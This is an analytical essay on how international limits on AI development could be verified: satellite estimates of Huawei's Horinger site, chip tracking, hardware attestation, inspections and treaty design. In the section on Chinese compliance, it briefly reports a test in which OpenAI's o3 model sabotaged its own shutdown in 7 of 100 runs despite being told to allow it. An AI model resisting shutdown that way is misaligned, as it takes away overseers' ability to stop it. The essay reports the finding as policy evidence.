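Chip factories are the easiest part of the supply chain to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

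It is harder to tell how many chips a known factory produces. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. Yet in *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It attributes this mainly to a shortage of memory, which counting wafers alone would not reveal.

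Large data centres are also hard to hide. The biggest ones use as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish data centres from warehouses in satellite images: cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts also use building permits, company statements and sometimes drones.

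On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its public database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The database leaves out most older sites and misses many below 100 megawatts. Governments have spies and better satellites, so they can probably find more.

### Measuring Horinger from above

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how such an estimate works. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, started with satellite images of three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, which left four buildings. They calculated that these buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment, based on the type, size and number of cooling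 units.

They then looked for signs of activity. In some images the cooling fans had coloured "ghosts", which meant the fans were turning, and in one image water vapour seemed to be visible above a tower. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also allows for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the area. Together these adjustments reduce the 286 megawatts to about 170.

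The images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into use four months after sale. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, which puts the site's capacity at about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

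The estimate is good enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times as much capacity. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. But if a treaty limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, nobody could tell from these figures whether Huawei was keeping to the limit.

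Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. That may be optimistic, because its analysts adjusted their cooling model to fit the same reference data they used to measure its errors. They also mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

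Satellites give early warning. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, so a rival had 20 months' notice, much as naval attachés had notice of a new battleship. But once the building is full of chips, its owner can switch them from a permitted task to a forbidden one without any construction.

### Chips that nobody can place

Sales records make it easier to identify a chip's owner than its location. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Customs records help fill in the national totals, but they miss smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks may account for a third of China's computing power.

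A hidden site needs only a small part of that unexplained stock. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Horinger's chips use more power for the same work, so 10 megawatts there would support only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. As chips become more efficient, a developer can fit more computing power into a building that satellites may miss.

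### Training runs, methods and finished models

A site's capacity limits how large a model its owner can train there. Huawei could carry out about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in one training run at Horinger, assuming the run used the whole site for 90 days at 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed. Satellite images would look much the same if Huawei instead used the site to answer chatbot users for those 90 days.

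Developers used to reveal more about their training. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges them to resume publishing the computing power, data and model design they used. Without such reports, outsiders depend on company claims and leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compared chip specifications to test what Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had told investors about Huawei's chips. It found the performance ratio he gave between Huawei and Nvidia chips broadly plausible, but such a comparison cannot show which chips trained a particular model.

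Training spread across several sites is even harder to detect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on one large run. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would together have more capacity than the central estimate for Horinger, but none would reach the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. They would therefore track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on finding secret buildings.

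Better training methods leave almost no physical trace. A researcher can test an idea on a few chips and share it in a short message, so outsiders learn of it mainly from publications, departing staff or a model that is better than its computing budget would suggest. Each improvement also reduces the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as this number falls, finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

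The use of finished models is probably the least visible step. Outsiders can try a public chatbot, but they cannot watch a company or an army use a model internally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to estimate what China uses its AI chips for. About 32 per cent of the estimated demand came from surveillance, military-related work, recommendation systems and unknown uses, the categories it found hardest to estimate. Monitoring everyone who runs a model requires knowing where every copy is, which is impossible once a developer has published the weights.

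### How attestation works

Suppose a government declares that a data centre will only run finished models and not train new ones. A foreign verifier could check this in four steps.

1. **A key.** The manufacturer builds a secret number, the private key, into each chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm a signature but cannot forge one. When the chip starts, it also checks that its basic software is an approved version.
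2. **A record.** The chip, or a device attached to it, records what it runs, including the model and the code. This record contains business secrets, so it stays in the data centre. The verifier receives only a hash, a short string calculated from the record. Any later change to the record would produce a different hash.
3. **A signature.** The chip signs the hash and the time, which ties the record to one piece of hardware and stops the operator from rewriting it afterwards.
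4. **A comparison.** The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the original records inside a secure machine. The machine checks them against the hashes, runs some of the work again and reports only whether the results match the declaration.

Checking an AI computation by rerunning it used to be difficult, because the same calculation on AI chips can give slightly different answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that these differences come from rounding, which software can predict and reproduce exactly. A mismatch is therefore harder to dismiss as noise.

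Random checks can catch large violations by examining a small share of records. If the verifier examines one record in a thousand and recognises any forbidden job it examines, the chance of catching an operator who hides 5,000 forbidden jobs is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. With ten forbidden jobs, the chance is about 1 per cent. A long training run, which leaves many records, is therefore much easier to catch than a few forbidden requests to a finished model.

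If everything works, attestation proves that a known chip ran the declared work at the declared time, but it proves nothing about undeclared chips. It fails if someone has extracted the chip's private key, which lets them sign false records on another machine, or if the chip left the factory with a hidden flaw.

A true record also does not reveal why someone did the work. The same training run might produce a model that finds software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes recording what goes into and comes out of each model, so that a secure machine can search for forbidden uses. That would reveal more about purpose, but companies would have to trust the machine with their customers' conversations.

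The parties also need to agree in advance what to do about a mismatch. Cankaya notes that it could come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. The agreement would soon collapse if every error counted as a violation, but if operators could explain any mismatch as a malfunction, cheating would be less risky for them.

### How ready it is

Parts of this system are already on sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes H100 chips with built-in keys, checks on their startup software and remote attestation. Cloud companies use these features for security, but the features were not designed to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. The gap between the protection they offer now and the protection needed against such a government "remains substantial but is narrowing".

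Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six largely independent layers of checking. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, separate network taps that copy the traffic between chips, and separate sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people need little preparation. How well those work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

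Cankaya is more pessimistic about the chips themselves. He thinks no one can yet prove that an advanced chip is free of hidden modifications, and that seals are unlikely to stop a highly capable government in the near future. His design therefore attaches simple network taps to existing equipment and uses cameras or guards to protect the taps. Each side would rely on processors it had made itself. This kind of attestation would still need physical access to the data centre.

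Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot verification system that uses network taps and repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a larger test of whether such a system can withstand attacks. The start-up is fitting monitoring equipment to 16 H100s that do real work at a government-funded institute. The institute's specialists will try to forge signatures, fake power readings and tamper with the hardware, and the results will be published even if the system fails. One goal is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. At a site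 with 100,000 chips, a 10 per cent error could conceal the work of 10,000.

Lucid says the result will not be good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. It also cites Amodo's assessment of the field, which finds significant progress on algorithms but rates secure installation, physical security and audits as not on track.

Shih, Song and colleagues are similarly cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. They divide verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that these vary in maturity and need more research and testing, as well as talks with officials and companies.

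Estimates of how long all this will take depend heavily on what counts as finished:

| Check | Time needed | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Can start at once | The host lets inspectors in |
| Network taps on existing equipment | Weeks or months to install, as a design goal | A finished design, parts already on sale and guarded sites |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test, as Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 | Installation comes afterwards |
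| Lucid's test on 16 chips | 18 months, or until about early 2028 | Success would still leave the problem of scale |
| Stronger security built into new chips | Years | Chipmakers adopt new designs, and owners may have to replace old chips |

Scher and Thiergart estimated that the engineering would take two years once somebody undertook it. Two years after their estimate, attestation is still at the stage of small pilots. The delay does not prove them wrong, but it suggests that an agreement signed in 2027 could not rely on attestation unless governments spent far more or accepted a system that nobody had tested at scale.

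### What inspectors could do in the meantime

Physical access can replace much of the missing technology. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately. These inspections would show where the declared chips were, but not what they were being used for.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. One proposal is to connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still send answers to users, but it could not exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables to check this, but they would not need access to the code.

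The crudest check is to switch the chips off. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a group of countries that limited the size of training runs. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe the plan, owners would move their chips into monitored sites and turn off any whose use nobody could verify. Inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without learning anything about its software. But the owner can't use the chips while they are off, which may be a serious loss for a company that has spent billions on them.

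These checks expose different kinds of information. A chip count reveals how much computing power a country has and where it is, which could help an enemy plan an attack. Cameras may show how a company arranges and cools its equipment. Rerunning work exposes the most if the secure machine leaks, because that machine handles code, data and model weights. Inspectors could also plant their own devices. Cankaya suggests using teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other, and giving the host a copy of every signal that leaves the monitoring equipment.

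Governments worried about this trade-off between reassurance and exposure might start with chip counts and slow cables, which need no access to code. But inspectors can only count chips in the buildings they enter. They would still need sales records, intelligence and informants to find chips elsewhere.

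## Which limits on AI could hold before attestation is ready

Inspectors could count chips and check cables years before anyone can prove what a chip has run. Until then, an AI agreement needs promises that governments would mostly keep even if inspectors couldn't fully check them. The mildest is an incident notice, in which one government warns another about a serious accident or attack involving AI. Governments could also ban particular uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons. They could announce large training runs in advance, cap the size of those runs, or halt the development of more capable AI.

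### Five promises compared

The ratings below are judgements, and several would change with the wording of the promise.

| Promise | Gain from cheating | Visibility of a breach | Parties needed | Clarity of the line | Loss to those who comply if another cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Low | Low, unless the harm spreads | Two | Low until they define "incident" | Small |
| Bans on particular uses | Low for nuclear launch, high for drones that pick targets | Low before use, mixed afterwards | States with the weapon | High if the ban is narrow | Depends on the weapon |
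| Advance notice of large runs | Moderate | High for large sites, low for what they run | Two, plus countries that host their chips | High, but the number goes out of date | A surprise, probably brief |
| Cap on runs | High | As above, and worse for a low cap | Two for a few years, then nearly all | As above | A rival's lead, possibly permanent |
| Full halt | Very high | High for chips that are switched off, low for research | Nearly all | High for training, low for research | The largest of the five |

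A government that hides an AI incident usually gains little beyond avoiding embarrassment. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of such incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council announcements, which use nearly the same words. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

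A ban on a particular use of AI is more likely to hold without verification if governments have little to gain from that use. Neither the US nor China has much reason to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so a ban on that might hold with almost no checking. An army whose drones keep losing radio contact with their pilots would gain much more by letting the drones choose targets. AsiaOne reported that Bessent told reporters competition over AI would not affect the understanding on human involvement that Trump and Xi reached in November. His claim is more plausible for nuclear launches than for drones.

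Daley works through the case of advance notice. Each side would declare any training run above a set amount of computation, and undeclared runs of that size would be forbidden. Both could keep developing AI, so they would give up only the chance to surprise each other. Two governments could make this promise, but they would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

### A draft treaty with a very low cap

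The most detailed plan for strong limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally train an equally capable model the same way. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable, so it is closer to a halt in AI development than to an ordinary cap on training.

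This limit would be hard to police from outside. By a rough calculation, about 160 H100 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, under the same assumptions that gave Huawei's Horinger site 5 × 10²⁶. Satellites reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, which could carry out about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Searching for buildings therefore cannot enforce a cap much below that number.

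The draft deals with this by tracking chips. It forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about two and a half years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. Finding the chips that already exist would require intelligence services, police, supply records and informants.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-Chinese agreement that nobody else joined might gain a couple of years. They would therefore start with a council of the two countries, draw in others with security guarantees and access to computing, and use sanctions against those that refused. They admit the plan would give up useful AI abilities and the American lead, expose some secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

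### Notice and a cap in the compliance model

The simple model can be used to compare advance notice with a cap, again with invented numbers. Suppose each government values next year's benefits at 0.8 of this year's, because an AI deal could easily collapse for unrelated reasons. If a deal is worth b a year, its future benefits are worth 4b today. A government that hides a run gains b from surprise, while one that breaks a cap gains 3b because its rival has held back. Either lead lasts one year.

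Under these assumptions, advance notice needs a 25 per cent chance of detection each year, and the cap needs 75 per cent.

If the lead becomes permanent, the yearly gain continues forever and is worth five times as much, so hiding a run gains 5b and breaking the cap gains 15b. Both exceed the 4b that a cheater puts at risk. Even guaranteed detection does not deter cheating if it comes after the lead is secure.

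A government deciding whether to cheat would not know whether its lead would last. If it puts the chance of a lasting lead at q, its expected gain from cheating is (1 + 4q) times the gain from a one-year lead. The cap cannot be sustained once q passes about 8 per cent. Notice can be sustained until q reaches 75 per cent, though by then only if cheating is certain to be detected.

Earlier detection changes this. If the rival learns of a forbidden run in time to match it or stop it, a cheater who is caught gains nothing. Complying then pays if

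p ≥ g/(g + 4b).

| Promise | When the rival finds out | Detection needed, one-year lead | Detection needed, permanent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Too late | 25% | Even certainty fails |
| Advance notice | In time | 20% | 56% |
| Cap | Too late | 75% | Even certainty fails |
| Cap | In time | 43% | 79% |

Daley makes the same point without algebra, arguing that a check provides "information, not a warning" if it reveals a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

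Governments probably can't get a 79 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden training run in time with today's methods, since satellites can show that a site is busy but not what it is doing. Nobody has measured the chance, but 20 or 25 per cent is more believable, because staff may talk and a surprisingly good model may reveal that its owner broke the limit.

The model has so far assumed that a government only benefits from a bigger training run. A government that feared losing control of the result would gain less by cheating. If it saw a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would cost it 20b, its expected gain would fall by 2b, from 3b to b, and the cap would need a 25 per cent chance of detection instead of 75. Fear of the technology could therefore help a cap hold as much as tripling the chance of detection would. But each government would have to believe that the other was afraid too,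 and Washington misjudged a rival's view of a weapon when it assumed that Moscow saw little use in germ weapons.

### Would China cheat, and would it matter?

Much of the argument over AI limits is about whether the greater danger is a rival's AI or AI built by anyone. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, see AI mainly as a source of national power. They expect China to sign an agreement and break it. In their view, Chinese leaders know that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, and that the Communist Party could exempt Chinese companies. China is also behind in models and hardware, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed down.

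They consider verification close to impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find the same equipment either way. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise. They cite estimates that the advantage over China could last five to ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China chips, has some of the weaknesses they find in treaties. It works only if officials can tell where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg concede that nobody polices this rigorously today. If policing improved enough to make denial work, the records it produced would also help a treaty's inspectors count chips. Those records still wouldn't show what the chips were doing, so that part of their objection to treaties stands.

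Scher and colleagues agree with Dodge and Hochberg that the two governments cannot trust each other, and would let each verify the other independently. Their deeper disagreement is about the value of winning a race, since winning is no use to a country that cannot control what it has built. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow it. They see such behaviour as a reason to stop powerful models from spreading, while Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody should build them yet.

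James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank, calls the demand for AI agreements premature but does not rule them out. He thinks an agreement would need a shared fear like the one the Cuban missile crisis left behind, as few parties as possible, and thresholds that last. The missile suppliers' club can define a dangerous missile by its range and payload, but nobody understands AI well enough to do the same. Lewis would add rules on AI to existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, and suspects that a separate AI agreement may never be necessary.

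Lewis's description of China as unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States is partly out of date, because the two governments have since agreed on the incident channel. But in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents have so far accepted only promises that do not slow development, as Lewis's conditions would predict. His advice to extend existing treaties also has a drawback, because the biological convention has no inspectors who could take on AI.

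### Rules on behaviour, and monitoring that reveals too much

Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on AI capabilities to fail because military and civilian AI look alike and are used everywhere. They suggest limiting what governments do with the technology, so that others can judge compliance by the effects. They acknowledge that a victim could then respond only after the damage was done.

A rule that takes effect only after a violation works best for behaviour that others can see. A country might be able to trace an AI-run attack on its power grid, but not to check whether a person had approved an air strike. Such a rule will also seem inadequate to anyone who fears an irreversible disaster.

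Daley is somewhat more hopeful about monitoring large training runs, because the clusters of chips they need are hard to hide. But one cluster may serve both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency, so monitors could learn a lot unrelated to the agreement.

He argues that better monitoring can make this worse. Suppose a laboratory reports only its total chip use each week. A rival with good analytical software could combine those reports with satellite images, job advertisements and publications to work out the laboratory's schedule. It could also store the reports and analyse them again with next year's AI. The monitored government therefore releases less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the deal at home use that doubt to demand deeper inspections, which put more secrets at risk.

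Daley mainly proposes designing checks that reveal whether a party has complied and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected side audit what the inspectors have collected. He does not know whether this would work against a government. He also wants experts to test evasion methods together, so that sceptics cannot block a deal by citing an untested theory, as some did by citing decoupled nuclear explosions.

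The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda, writing with James McKeon, puts still more weight on politics. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) writes that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also set limits. He warns against planning only for the worst case and wants engineers to prepare now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in their Joint Verification Experiments, when both countries' flags flew over the Nevada test site. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange among verification experts.

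Such preparation suits several sides of the debate. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for the day governments decide to act, and Daley points out that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI experts would have to work far faster. Dodge and Hochberg would probably object, because they argue that past arms treaties let cheats learn more about the regulated weapons than honest parties did. Joint tests on old chips and harmless models would reduce that risk, though the results might then be less informative about the newest equipment.

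### How long the deal lasts and how to leave it

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight earlier agreements end. None of them set out conditions under which the whole treaty would have served its purpose. Their terms for ending mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

He recommends a five-year cap on training. During those years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. Governments would then have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

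The five-year term gives negotiators a deadline, but Finke accepts that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the time to prepare for larger runs.

The model suggests that a fixed end date would seriously weaken an agreement if governments expected no successor. With the numbers used above and detection that comes too late, the notice rule would need a 42 per cent chance of detection in the first of five years, up from 25 per cent. With two years left after the current one, it would need 69 per cent. The cap would fail from the first year even if detection were certain. A review date, after which the deal continues unless the parties change it, avoids much of this problem but makes a bad rule harder to remove.

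Finke would let a country withdraw after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, such as a state outside the agreement getting enough chips to catch up with the leaders. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so signatories would have time to respond. By comparison, the Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, while the Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice and allowed nobody to leave for about fourteen years.

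Four months is also longer than the 90-day run assumed for Horinger, so a rival with chips ready could complete its own run before the withdrawal took effect. The rival loses this protection if the departing government has been preparing in secret, or if the rival has had to move its chips to sites that cannot train large models. Easy exit makes the deal's future less valuable, but it gives a government that wants to leave an alternative to cheating. Finke would omit the exit clause if no outside country could build frontier AI.

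### Suspicion, informants and a timetable for checks

Governments should also decide in advance how to respond to suspicious evidence. Suppose a country cheats in one year out of ten, and the monitors detect 75 per cent of its breaches but also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years. Over a hundred years, they would raise on average 7.5 correct alarms and 4.5 false ones. More than a third of the alarms would be false, so ending the deal at the first one would be reckless.

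Daley recommends a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious run, followed by increasingly severe consequences. The accused country might first have to accept closer inspection, then lose access to the other country's markets. But these penalties work only if governments impose them. Dodge and Hochberg recall that Germany's neighbours knew it was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did too little to stop it.

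Insiders matter more here than in most arms agreements because outsiders see so little. If each person who knows of a hidden run has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, 29 such people would provide the 25 per cent chance of detection that advance notice needs. The cap needs a 75 per cent chance, which would take 138 people. If fear of dismissal or prosecution halved each person's chance of speaking, the numbers needed would rise to 58 and 277. An agreement could help by giving staff a secure way to report to a joint body and by forbidding signatories to punish them. A Chinese engineer would have good reason to doubt such a promise, and so might an American with a security clearance. As AI does more of the work of building AI, fewer people may know about a run.

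The checks could be introduced in stages. When they sign, governments could declare their large sites, let inspectors count the chips there and begin announcing training runs. They could then install network taps. After the test on 16 chips, which should finish in early 2028, they could decide whether to use repeated calculations as a check. Scher and colleagues also propose phasing in their agreement. Inspectors would start with ongoing physical access to chips, and signatories would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that need fewer visits.

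Research on older treaties offers some support for starting with light checks. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds partial evidence that states match oversight to a weapon's danger. It suggests that AI rules could do this more easily by varying the number of checks than by varying how intrusive they are. But it argues that deep access matters most when governments are most tempted to cheat. Light checks would therefore suit a rule requiring advance notice better than a cap.

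### When the stopgap stays, or AI moves first

A government that has signed an interim agreement may lose interest in the harder agreement meant to follow it. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification system after more than fifty years. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. States took another 33 years to adopt a treaty that covered them, and it is still not in force. A separate article in AMC Insights (2026) finds that in the 2000s states made no new verified agreements of the kind it studied. It attributes the earlier ones to a period of mutual trust and vulnerability that has since ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

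A deadline for each new check would help only if missing it had a consequence. Ending the whole agreement would be a poor choice, because a party that wanted to leave could delay the equipment. Governments could instead agree that, if the taps were late, owners would have to split their chips into smaller groups with slow connections between them, which would give companies a reason to want the taps.

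A stopgap limit could also outlast the danger. Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last decades, and Finke warns that interested parties may try to keep limits in place after AI has become safe. The new organisation he proposes would give governments a basis for lifting the limits, but governments would still have to agree to do so.

The opposite risk is that AI changes too fast for such a deal to work. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On that timetable, a five-year deal signed in 2027 would come under the most strain in its first year, before the 16-chip test had finished. That is also when a government might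 most plausibly believe that a short lead could become permanent.

The forecast about AI researchers assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so an effective cap could make it wrong. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts who expected more time, with median dates for AI automating AI research ranging from 2028 to 2033. Even the later dates leave little time for a check that takes several years to develop and install.

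A cap also weakens as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when governments signed would take about 3 × 10²⁴ five years later. If governments lowered the cap at the same rate, after one year it would be below the level that satellites can help enforce. Daley adds that developers can now give a finished model new abilities by letting it reason for longer, which involves no new training run to declare.

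Governments could therefore tie reviews to events as well as dates. One trigger might be a developer's AI taking over most of the developer's research, although outsiders would depend on the company or its staff to tell them. Governments could start with the parts of a deal that need no new equipment: a definition of an incident, a narrow ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, and protection for staff who report breaches. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
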